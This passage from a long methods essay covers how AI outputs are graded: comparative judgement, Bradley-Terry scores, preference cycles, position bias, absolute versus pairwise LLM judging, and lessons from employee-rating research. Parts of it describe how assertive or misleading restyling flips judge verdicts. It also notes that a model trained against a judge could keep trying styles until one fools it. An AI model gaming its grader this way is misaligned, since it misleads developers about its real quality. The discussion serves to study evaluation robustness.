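Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real English essays. Adaptive pairing gave a reported reliability of 0.97. The figure fell to 0.82 (later revised to 0.84) when judges compared every pair in a subset of the essays, and a separate study without adaptive pairing gave 0.70 (later revised to 0.72). Yet the scores from the non-adaptive study correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, so its lower reliability didn't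 make it less valid.

According to Hamilton and Tawn, this criticism led the platform Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive and No More Marking, the largest platform, to stop investigating an adaptive scheme. Hamilton and Tawn think this gives up a real gain in efficiency over a problem that better statistics can fix. They simulated 100 items with 20 comparisons each and tested four corrections for extreme scores. All four worked well with random pairs, but only one greatly reduced the bias with adaptive pairs. It adds a small fraction of a win and a loss between every two items, including those at opposite ends of the scale, which adaptive pairing avoids comparing. A further method, which estimates the bias by simulation and subtracts it, removed most of the remaining bias.

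A developer who uses adaptive pairing can also set aside some randomly chosen pairs and check how well the fitted scores predict the judges' choices on them. If the scores are spread too far apart, they will predict more lopsided results than the judges give.

### Cycles in preference

Every method so far assumes that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A judge can break this rule without making any random errors. Consider three lease summaries with these qualities, and a judge who prefers whichever is better on more criteria:

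| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Summary B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Summary C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Summary B beats A on completeness and clarity, C beats B on accuracy and clarity, and A beats C on accuracy and completeness. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three the same score, since each has one win. Absolute ratings can't form a cycle like this if each summary keeps a single score, but that doesn't show which summary a tenant should prefer. Here, adding up each summary's scores on the three criteria also gives a three-way tie.

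In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLM judges produce cycles. They used AlpacaEval, which normally ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. For each instruction, a judge compared three models' answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions produced a cycle, and the rate was highest when all three models were similar in ability. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9%, only slightly below the 25% expected from a judge that tossed a coin.

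Position bias causes many of these cycles. The order of the answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three choices on over 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where order made no difference, perhaps because it weighed different qualities in different pairs. Giving the judge a checklist reduced cycles only slightly. Asking it to reason first reduced position bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both. *ELSPR* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, also describes only a limited benefit from changing the prompt. Both judges are now old, so current ones may have lower rates.

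When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 models they compared. But the ranking still depended on which model served as the baseline. When they used each model in turn, only 20% kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. Some of these changes would occur even with a perfectly consistent judge, because models with nearly equal win rates easily swap places.

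Averaging over prompts can also break the Bradley-Terry pattern, even when the judge is consistent on every prompt. Suppose the judge ranks model X first, Z second and Y third on half the prompts, and Y first, X second and Z third on the other half. X and Y are even overall, as are Y and Z, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that X and Z are even too, although X beats Z on every prompt.

Comparing all the models with one another makes the ranking less dependent on a single baseline. Using this method and a correction for answer length, Xu and colleagues raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.821 to 0.863. With 20 models, 13 pairs are then in the wrong order instead of 17. They also tested an adaptive scheme that ranks a new model among 20 others by comparing it with 5 of them instead of all 20, and it matched the human ranking almost as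 well as the full tournament. This agreement is more convincing than a high reliability coefficient, because adaptive pairing can inflate the coefficient but not the agreement with a separate set of human votes.

### Restoring a level with fixed reference outputs

Because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores have meaning, the scores can't show whether any system is good enough. Three chatbots that all give dangerous medical advice could have the same wins and losses against one another as three that give safe advice.

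A developer can tie the scores to an absolute standard by including outputs of known quality in the comparisons. Suppose experts choose a lease summary that is only just good enough to give to a tenant, and the developer fixes its score at 0. A new summary with a score of 0.8 should beat that reference 69% of the time, while one with a negative score is probably below the standard. With two references, the developer can also convert scores to a rating scale. If summaries that experts rated 3 and 4 have Bradley-Terry scores of 0 and 1.2, a new summary with a score of 0.6 corresponds to a rating of about 3.5, assuming that ratings rise evenly with scores between the two references.

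The reference has to be a real output whose quality people agree on. One correction that Hamilton and Tawn tested adds an imaginary item of average quality with a score of 0, but this item can't serve as a fixed reference because the average depends on which items are in the set.

Exam boards have a similar problem when they try to keep a grade equally demanding from year to year. Williamson (2022), in *How are standard-maintaining activities based on Comparative Judgement affected by mismarking*, calls this an important use of comparative judgement and examines what happens when the scripts shown to judges have the wrong marks. Similarly, if experts approve a reference summary for grading AI systems without noticing that it misstates the rent, every system that beats it will look better than it is.

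Using several references at each level reduces the effect of one badly chosen reference and of any odd preference the judge has about a particular output. The references should also be close in quality to the outputs under test, because a reference that loses every comparison shows only that the outputs are better, not by how much. Keeping the same references when the judge model changes lets the developer see whether the new judge applies a different standard.

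For safety, judges must compare replies on the specific risk. A judge who chooses the better reply overall may prefer a clear, helpful answer with one dangerous instruction to a clumsy but harmless reference. A system can also have a high average score even if a small share of its replies are dangerous, so the developer has to compare individual replies with the reference. One comparison per reply is rarely enough, since a reply exactly at the limit set by the reference wins half the time. Even a reply that is 1 point better on the Bradley-Terry scale loses 27% of its comparisons. Taking the majority of five independent comparisons reduces that to 12%, but makes the test five times as expensive.

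## Absolute and pairwise judgement tested side by side

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) helped make pairwise grading of chatbots common. It compared LLM judges with 58 experts and thousands of members of the public, who gave their preferences between chatbot answers. Zheng and colleagues reported that strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

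The paper also gave a reason to prefer comparisons: a judge that scores one answer at a time may miss small differences. Two lease summaries might both earn a 4, but a grader who sees them together notices that only one gives the notice period. *Who can we trust?* (2026) still describes comparisons as generally more stable than scores and closer to human judgement. But seeing answers side by side also draws attention to differences that don't matter, such as one summary sounding more confident.

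### When the worse answer sounds better

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features could change a judge's verdict. Four open models judged pairs of MT-Bench answers in two ways, by comparing them directly and by scoring each one from 1 to 7. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, but was told to leave the facts and any mistakes unchanged. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, the researchers counted a flip.

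For a second test, the researchers wrote 400 prompts that each combined a question with formatting rules a program could check, such as a set number of paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote answers and restyled versions of them, all of which followed every rule. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting rules, so the right verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Flips, absolute | Flips, pairwise | Ties on equal answers, absolute | Ties on equal answers, pairwise |
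|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of absolute ones. The larger judges did no better than the small ones, and the three styles worked about equally well. (The paper describes the absolute scores as probability-weighted means, which would almost never be exactly equal for two different texts, so the tie rates presumably use whole-number scores.)

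Some of the flips may have been justified, because o3-mini may have made a muddled answer clearer while changing its tone. Several of the original answers came from weak models such as Alpaca-13B. A neutral rewrite would have shown how many verdicts change for this reason.

The low flip rate for absolute scores could also mean that the scores hardly vary. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip and would tie on every equal pair, but it couldn't tell better answers from worse ones. To test for this, the researchers wrote answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules and measured how often the two larger judges put the fully compliant answer first.

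When the answers' style was left unchanged, judges usually picked the better answer in both formats, especially when the worse one broke several rules. When the worse answer was also made assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply for answers that broke one or two rules, while absolute accuracy stayed about the same. A judge that gave every answer the same score would have failed this test, so at least part of absolute scoring's robustness to assertiveness is real.

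Breaking one rule out of three is a large fault on a seven-point scale, so the test doesn't show that absolute scores can detect small differences. On MT-Bench, where no program can check which answer is better, coarse scores may still explain part of the low flip rate.

Tripathi and colleagues also showed that a change of tone can move models up a leaderboard. They ranked six models and made the answers of the bottom three more assertive. These models climbed sharply in the pairwise ranking but moved less in the ranking from absolute scores. However, the bottom three on absolute scores included GPT-4, which was the strongest of the six by most other measures. Unless this is an error in the paper, the absolute ranking was harder to manipulate but less accurate to begin with.

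### Reasoning about each answer alone

An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), found that the better format depended on the kind of answers. It tested judges on 319 adversarial pairs from the LLMBar dataset, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks better. It also used 1,131 human judgements of ordinary MT-Bench answers. The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with the human label. The "hybrid" columns are for a method explained below.

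| Judge | Adversarial: absolute | Adversarial: pairwise | Adversarial: hybrid | MT-Bench: absolute | MT-Bench: pairwise | MT-Bench: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

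On the adversarial pairs, absolute scoring beat pairwise comparison by 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but by only 2 points with GPT-4o. The 2-point gap amounts to six pairs and could easily be chance. Better judges seem harder to mislead in either format.

The pairwise advantage on MT-Bench is probably exaggerated, because the researchers used whole-number scores there, which often tie, but used probability-weighted means on the adversarial pairs. When Wang and colleagues used weighted means for both formats, GPT-4o's best results on MT-Bench were 83.6% for separate scores and 87.3% for comparisons, a gap of 4 points instead of 17. Their test was also easier, because it kept only pairs on which all the human graders agreed.

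To find out why comparisons went wrong, Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 incorrect pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaws in the worse answer but chose it anyway. This suggested that the judge had trouble weighing the two answers rather than spotting mistakes.

In the hybrid method PREPAIR, the judge first writes an assessment of each answer without seeing the other, then compares the answers with both assessments available. This takes three calls instead of one, although the judge can reuse an assessment when the same answer appears in several pairs.

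Assessing the two answers separately helps weaker judges. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 54.2% when it wrote its two assessments separately and 37.6% when it wrote them with both answers in view. GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.2% either way. Across six judges, PREPAIR raised adversarial accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points (the paper's figure of 24.48% is a relative increase). On MT-Bench, it lowered accuracy by about 3 points for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. All these models are now old, and GPT-4o's results suggest that a strong current judge would gain little.

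### Firm choices between nearly equal answers

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini score and compare the same 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each way. Both answers in each pair were good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Their mean scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. When comparing the answers directly, the judges still usually picked a winner, but on average 13.6% of their choices went against their own majority verdict.

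The instability was concentrated in certain pairs. Each judge contradicted its majority verdict more than 20% of the time on 8 of the 29 pairs, but the median rates were only 4% and 6%. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

Yagubyan concludes that forced choices produce apparent winners when differences are weak or non-existent. This conclusion rests partly on a significance test that found no significant difference between the scores of the two models' answers. But that test only detects an overall difference. If the judge preferred one model on some tasks and the other on others, these preferences would cancel out.

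The scores for each task contain more evidence. A single score had a standard deviation of about 0.60 over repeated runs, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of

$$0.60 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{50}} = 0.12$$

Noise alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10. The observed gaps are twice and almost four times that size, so the judges detected small differences in many of the pairs. The gaps might have been larger if the scores had not been so close to the top of the scale.

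The judges' pairwise choices were more repeatable than comparisons of two single scores. With a true gap of 0.36 and this much noise, the answer with the higher mean would get the higher score only about two-thirds of the time, whereas the judges' choices matched their majority verdict about 86% of the time. Repeatable choices can still be wrong, and the study had no human labels for these answers to check them against. A judge could have repeatedly chosen the more assertive answer.

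### When equal scores hide real differences

A tie was correct for the answers that Tripathi and colleagues made equal, but ordinary answers with the same score often differ in quality. The best recent evidence for pairwise judging comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026). GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers to real users' prompts, once by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and once by comparing the two answers in each pair.

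| Measure | Absolute | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when it chose a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, counting ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of possible gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The last row shows how well the judge does when it is used to choose which answer a user sees. Random choice would score 0% and perfect choice 100%.

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, which explains many of the ties. In 3,662 pairs, it gave both answers the same score, although the reference labels marked one as better. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it chose a winner 98% of the time and matched the reference label in 78.5% of cases, so it could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't show.

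The study's reference labels are a weakness. They are scores that came with the dataset, and Landesberg acknowledges that they are only proxies for quality. If the labels favour the same superficial features as GPT-5, the pairwise format looks more accurate because it shares that bias. The test also included 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the overall task easier.

A smaller test had the opposite result. The judge had to find the best of four answers, either by scoring each one or by comparing all six pairs. With GPT-4.1 mini, absolute scoring achieved 26.2% of the possible gain and comparisons achieved 12.3%. With GPT-5, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. The judge made only one call per pair, so it saw each pair in only one order, which may have reduced its accuracy.

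This reversal deserves less weight than the main result because it rests on only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1 mini and 40 for GPT-5. It is also hard to explain why GPT-5's scores achieved 79.8% here but only about 21% on thousands of prompts in the main benchmark. On 3,741 of those prompts, combining the available comparisons achieved 51.3%.

The strength of the judge also seems to matter. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when comparing two answers and 88.0% when scoring them separately. Their three smaller judges did better with separate scores. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached 79.3% with separate scores and at most 76.8% when given both answers together. The researchers suggest that only a powerful judge can make good use of the second answer.

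#### Better order or better placement

Pairwise methods can also appear more accurate because their scores fall in a better part of the scale. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites a study by Shibata and Miyamura in which Llama 3.1 8B graded student essays. Its weighted kappa was 0.021 when it scored the essays separately and 0.633 when it compared them. Because kappa also penalises scoring every essay too high, these figures don't show whether comparing improved the ranking of the essays.

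In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o mini judge 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference by their abstracts. The model rated each abstract from 1 to 10 in one test and compared abstracts in pairs in the other. The researchers converted the pairwise choices to Elo ratings and rescaled these to the same range. The rank correlation with the human reviewers' scores was 0.422 for the direct ratings and 0.410 for the comparisons, so the two methods ranked the papers about equally well.

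But when the researchers rejected every paper with a score below 6, they rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6 if they used the ratings, and 66.4% if they used the comparisons. GPT-4o mini had rated almost every paper between 6 and 8. The researchers had stretched the Elo ratings from the comparisons to run from 1 to 10, which necessarily put some papers near the bottom.

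The researchers then set each method's cut-off to reject 59.5% of papers, the true rejection rate, and tested both methods on all 11,513 scored submissions. Kappa for ratings rose from 0.004 to 0.112, slightly above the 0.079 for comparisons. Neither method was good enough to select papers, since a single human reviewer reached a kappa of 0.341 against the other reviewers. Ratings required about a quarter as many calls, but comparisons still made it easier to pick out the very best papers. In the smaller sample, 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest rating, so no rating cut-off could produce a top 20.

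### Human graders

People's ratings and choices also conflict. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected both for the same pairs of chatbot answers. The preference implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct choice about 60% of the time, both for people and for an LLM judge. Some of these disagreements are not contradictions, because someone can rate two answers 5 out of 7 and still slightly prefer one.

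The human graders also seemed to value different things in the two formats. They gave higher ratings to denser answers but favoured accuracy when comparing answers. Tripathi and colleagues found almost the opposite for LLM judges, so evidence that comparison distracts LLM judges may not apply to people.

Direct scoring and pairwise comparison can disagree on individual pairs and still produce similar rankings. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports that on one dataset, experts' direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Bradley-Terry scores from human comparisons. When Qwen 2.5 72B scored each text separately, its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the same Bradley-Terry scores.

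Both kinds of label can be useful for training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Zhilin Wang and colleagues at Nvidia added human preferences to a dataset that already had ratings of the same answers. They then trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, on each kind of label, and neither kind had a clear advantage. Their best model was trained on ratings first and then on preferences, and scored 94.1% on RewardBench.

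OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses comparisons to evaluate professional work such as legal briefs and engineering designs. Experts in each occupation compare pieces of work without knowing which came from a person and which from a model. Human experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The experts therefore often disagreed even when they had both pieces in front of them. The results don't show whether absolute ratings would have been more or less reliable. Because the model's work is compared with a professional's, the win rate is easier to relate to practical use than a win rate between two chatbots.

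### Showing pairs in both orders and allowing ties

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues studied position bias with 15 LLM judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. They repeated the same comparisons to check that changes in verdict were not just random. The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and average the results.

To see what this repairs, suppose that A is better than B by $d$ on the Bradley-Terry scale and that the first answer gets an unearned bonus of $b$. Averaged over both orders, A's chance of winning is

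$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-b)}}\right]$$

If the answers are equally good, A's win rate averaged over both orders is exactly 50%, however large the bonus. If A is better by 1 point, it would win 73% of the time without a bonus, 69% with a bonus of 1, and only 55% with a bonus of 3. Swapping the order therefore stops the bias from favouring either answer, but detecting a real difference with a strongly biased judge still takes many more comparisons.

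In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) measured this on 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. For four of the six judges, the table shows how often the judge chose the same text in both orders and how well the judge's final ranking matched the teachers'.

| Judge | Same choice, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter of pairs | Rank correlation with teachers |
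|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Order mattered most when the texts were close in quality. Gemma 3 4B changed its choice on 78% of pairs when the order was swapped, always favouring the first text, yet its ranking was about as accurate as that of GPT-5.4 nano. Its contradictory choices counted as ties, and the remaining choices were enough to put the texts roughly in order.

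Across the six judges and two sets of texts, ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the furthest pairs, but only 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker conclude that overall position bias is a poor way to choose a judge. That conclusion fits the ranking of many items, where errors on close pairs matter little, but it fits less well when a developer is choosing between two similar models.

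Swapping the order of two answers doesn't stop a judge from preferring an assertive tone, because an answer has the same tone in either position. Tripathi and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and 35% of preferences still flipped. Absolute scoring avoids order effects only if the judge sees one output at a time. When Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o mini score five papers in the same prompt, a paper's position affected its score.

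Judges seldom use a tie option, which limits how much it helps with equal answers. It works better to record a tie when the verdict changes after the order of the answers is swapped, since such changes are most common on close pairs. This method still misses some equal pairs, because a judge that favours an irrelevant feature of one answer will choose that answer in both orders.

The treatment of ties can considerably change how often graders appear to agree. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, notes that human graders on MT-Bench agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as a verdict and 81% when ties were excluded. Part of the increase is due to chance, because graders are more likely to agree by luck with two labels than with three. If they used all the labels equally often, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would still rise from about 0.45 to 0.62.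 Excluding ties removes the pairs that graders find hardest to separate, so the higher figure overstates how well they agree on a typical pair.

### When each format did better

The format matters most when answers are close in quality. In Landesberg's test, pairwise accuracy ranged from 66.3% for small differences to 94.1% for large ones. Absolute scores can usually separate answers with large differences too, but they often give the same score to answers that differ only slightly. If two answers are equally good, a tie is correct and a pairwise winner is spurious. The results of Landesberg and of Tripathi and colleagues are compatible because pairwise comparison can detect some small differences that absolute scores miss and also report some that don't exist.

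Whether a criterion is objective is a less reliable guide to which method works better. Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scoring for correctness and instruction-following, and their formatting test supports this for rules a judge can check by reading one answer. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which also have correct answers, GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time with comparisons and 88.0% with separate scores. A second answer that reaches a different result may alert the judge to a mistake. On subjective criteria, comparisons did better than ratings with MT-Bench's chatbot answers but ranked conference papers no better.

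Absolute scoring has its clearest advantage when someone has a reason to game a weak judge. RewardBench includes a set of hard pairs, many with deliberately misleading answers. When Llama 3.1 8B judged these pairs without reasoning first, it picked the better answer 58.8% of the time by scoring each answer separately and 44.1% of the time, which is below chance, by comparing them directly. GPT-4o was right 79.8% of the time with separate scores and 79.4% with comparisons, so a strong judge may be safe to use in either format against misleading answers of this kind. However, these answers were fixed in advance, and a model trained against the judge could keep producing new styles until one worked.

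## What research on rating employees found, and what transfers

For about a century, psychologists have studied how managers rate employees. Employers have tried longer and shorter scales, written descriptions for each score, comparisons between colleagues, and quotas for low scores, and most of these ideas have a counterpart in AI grading. But a manager knows the employee, rates a year of work largely from memory, and has to deal with the employee's reaction. A finding about managers therefore applies to AI grading only if its cause is also present when an annotator or an LLM judge reads an answer.

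### From graphic scales to behavioural anchors

The most common format is the graphic rating scale, on which a manager marks how much of a trait, such as initiative, an employee shows. The scale usually has five or seven points and is quick to fill in, but two managers can have quite different ideas of what a 4 for initiative means.

In 1963, Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed using descriptions of behaviour as anchors. People who know the job first describe incidents of good and bad work and group them by topic. A second group sorts the same incidents without seeing the first group's answers, and the designers drop any that the two groups put under different topics. Judges then score how good each remaining incident is, and those they score consistently become the anchors. A scale made this way for lease summaries might have "gives the rent but not the date it is due" next to the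 3.

Collecting incidents is slow. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) describes an earlier project on military officers in which researchers gathered and analysed more than 3,000 incidents. The council also cites evidence that supervisors don't remember employees' work as specific incidents. In 1987, Walter Borman found that supervisors thought about performance in broad terms such as maturity, organisation and technical proficiency. A supervisor who fills in a behavioural scale may therefore start from a general impression ("she is reliable") and pick the behaviour that fits it.

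The new scales didn't clearly improve ratings. *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) compared behaviourally anchored scales with two simpler formats. Thirty graduate students rated three professors who had taught them all. Ratings in all three formats showed leniency and a form of halo, in which a general impression of a person influences every separate rating. Because there were only three professors, the experiment provided little evidence about how well each format separates good teachers from bad ones.

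In 1980, Frank Landy and James Farr, who had both developed behavioural scales, decided that the benefits were too small and called for a halt to research on formats. Researchers turned to how raters notice, remember and weigh information. The National Research Council similarly concluded in 1991 that formats have relatively little effect on the statistical quality of ratings, as long as the dimensions are well chosen and the anchors are clear. It also found that reliability drops with fewer than three categories, which fits the theory for short scales.

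DeNisi and Murphy (2017) reviewed a century of this research in *Performance Appraisal and Performance Management*, covering eight areas, including scale formats. According to *New approaches to dealing with performance management*, they concluded that researchers had learned something about improving individuals' performance but still knew very little about how those improvements affect a firm's performance.

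The case against format research has a weakness, because many of the early studies judged a format by how much leniency or halo its ratings showed, without independently measuring how well the employees had worked. If leniency and halo are poor guides to accuracy, those studies could have missed real differences between formats. Some later studies with better criteria did find differences. In 2001, Borman and colleagues tested a computer-adaptive scale, in which the rater repeatedly picks the statement in a pair that better fits the employee, and the computer uses each answer to choose the next pair. It was more reliable, valid and accurate than either graphic or behaviourally anchored scales.

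### Why "rater errors" are poor guides to accuracy

Personnel psychologists traditionally looked for signs of bad rating in the scores themselves. They took mostly high scores as a sign of leniency, scores bunched in the middle as a sign of central tendency, and similar scores across different skills as a sign of halo. In 1989, Kevin Murphy and William Balzer found that these signs are a poor guide to how accurate the ratings are.

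*Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016), a published debate among psychologists and managers, explains why scores alone can't separate a manager's bias from employees' actual performance. If one manager gives her staff 4s and 5s and another gives his 2s and 3s, she may be lenient, he may be severe, or her team may be better. Similarly, an employee's ratings for planning and writing may be close because the manager rated both from a general impression of her, or because people who plan well also tend to write well.

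The two graders below score the same five lease summaries:

| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 | Summary 4 | Summary 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Grader A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Grader B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Grader A's scores show clear central tendency but correlate with true quality at 0.87. Grader B uses each score once, averaging exactly 3, so B shows neither leniency nor central tendency, but B's scores correlate with true quality at −0.30.

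Accuracy studies avoid this problem by showing all raters the same recorded performances and comparing their ratings with the pooled scores of several experts. The debaters who want to abolish ratings conclude from such studies that error measures are "virtually useless" as indicators of accuracy. They add that different measures of accuracy are often almost unrelated. For example, a rater can judge a team's average level correctly but be wrong about who is best.

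An LLM judge's cluster of 7s and 8s may likewise be correct. GPT-4o mini's ratings of conference papers were bunched together, for example, but they ranked the papers about as well as its comparisons did. Only an independent standard, like the one in the clock-drawing study, can show whether a cluster is a mistake.

### Teaching raters a shared standard

One kind of rater training warns people about leniency, halo and central tendency and tells them to avoid these errors. Raters then spread out their scores a little more, but the opponents of ratings in Adler and colleagues' paper note that this may make the scores less accurate. If the whole team did well, a rater who has learned to avoid high scores will mark some people down without good reason. Telling an LLM judge to "use the full scale" could similarly lead it to mark down some answers when all of them are good.

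Frame-of-reference training instead gives raters a common standard. A trainer explains what each dimension covers, shows examples of work at different levels, and asks the raters to score them. The trainer then explains how experts scored them and why. David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt's 1994 review found that this training improved raters' accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. Sylvia Roch and colleagues' updated review in 2012 found a smaller average gain of 0.50 standard deviations, which means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones.

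These experiments usually measure accuracy as agreement with experts, and the training teaches raters the same experts' standard. If the experts overvalue a confident manner, trained raters will too, and they will still count as more accurate. This matters less when a developer wants graders to apply a particular policy, such as a definition of harmful advice, because agreement with the people who wrote the policy is then close to the goal.

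The training seems to help much less in real workplaces. According to the opponents of ratings in the debate, raters agree a bit more after it, but neither kind of training has markedly improved ratings in organisations. They think managers often don't want to give accurate ratings, which training can't fix. If they are right, training might work better with paid annotators, who have fewer reasons to distort a score.

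There is little direct evidence on whether training raters makes them agree more when they grade AI systems. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 151 people two practice items with feedback before they rated chatbot replies. The raters' agreement on single replies was modest, with intraclass correlations between 0.18 and 0.43. Contreras suggests that more extensive training might raise agreement, but the study didn't compare different amounts of training.

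For an LLM judge, the closest equivalent to a training course is a prompt with scored examples, which made GPT-5 much better at recognising the best clock drawings. The judge gets the same examples before every item, so it can't gradually forget the standard as a person might. But it doesn't practise or receive corrections unless a developer trains it on them, so the comparison is loose.

### Managers' reasons for giving the wrong score

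Managers often have good reasons to give a score they don't believe. Adler and colleagues list reasons managers commonly give for rating someone too high, including getting the person more money, avoiding a confrontation, and making a weak employee attractive to another department. A manager may also think low scores for the team would reflect badly on the manager. Managers may rate someone too low, for example, to create a paper trail for a dismissal. Few organisations reward accurate ratings or penalise inflated ones.

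If these motives matter, ratings should be higher when pay or promotion depends on them. Roughly half of the individual studies found this effect. *Where All the Children Are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) combined 22 studies, totaling 57,775 ratings or participants, and found that ratings for administrative purposes were about a third of a standard deviation higher than those for research or employee development. If scores are normally distributed, a shift of that size would raise the share of employees above a bonus threshold from 20% to about 31%.

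Annotators who grade chatbot answers usually have no relationship with whoever wrote them and don't face an awkward meeting after giving a low score, so they lack a manager's reason to be kind. Other motives could still lower the quality of their scores. Annotators paid per item gain by working fast, and those whose pay depends on agreeing with other annotators may choose a safe middle score over an accurate extreme one.

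An LLM judge has no salary or colleagues, so managers' motives for rating generously can't explain a high average score from it. Other possible explanations include a preference for certain numbers or a misunderstanding of the rubric. The judge may also have learned a habit of generous scoring from human reviews in its training data. A developer could test for this habit by having a judge score the same outputs with prompts that state different purposes, such as research and a release decision, and comparing any difference in scores with the judge's ordinary variation between runs.

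### Comparing employees with one another

A manager who must say which of two employees is better can't rate both as excellent. Robert Heneman (1986) combined 23 studies that compared supervisors' ratings with results such as sales or output. The average correlation was higher when supervisors compared employees with one another than when they rated each on an absolute scale. The format didn't explain all the variation between studies.

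Heneman's averages are "corrected", which means that he adjusted them to estimate what the correlation would be without random measurement error. The usual correction for unreliable ratings is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}$$

The effect of correcting for unreliable ratings depends heavily on the reliability one assumes. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, put the average agreement between two supervisors' ratings of overall performance at 0.52. Correcting with that figure raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.42. Some researchers dispute the figure and have suggested a provisional value of 0.80, which would raise the correlation only to 0.34.

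Viswesvaran and colleagues also warn against using a rater's self-consistency in this formula, because it is always higher than agreement between raters, which biases the results. The same mistake is easy to make with an LLM judge that repeats its own scores almost perfectly.

Goffin and Olson (2011), in *Is It All Relative?*, found a similar advantage for comparative ratings in research on jobs, attitudes and personality. They suggest that people may be better at comparing because of how human social thinking evolved. That explanation wouldn't apply to LLM judges, although they could still be better at comparing for other reasons.

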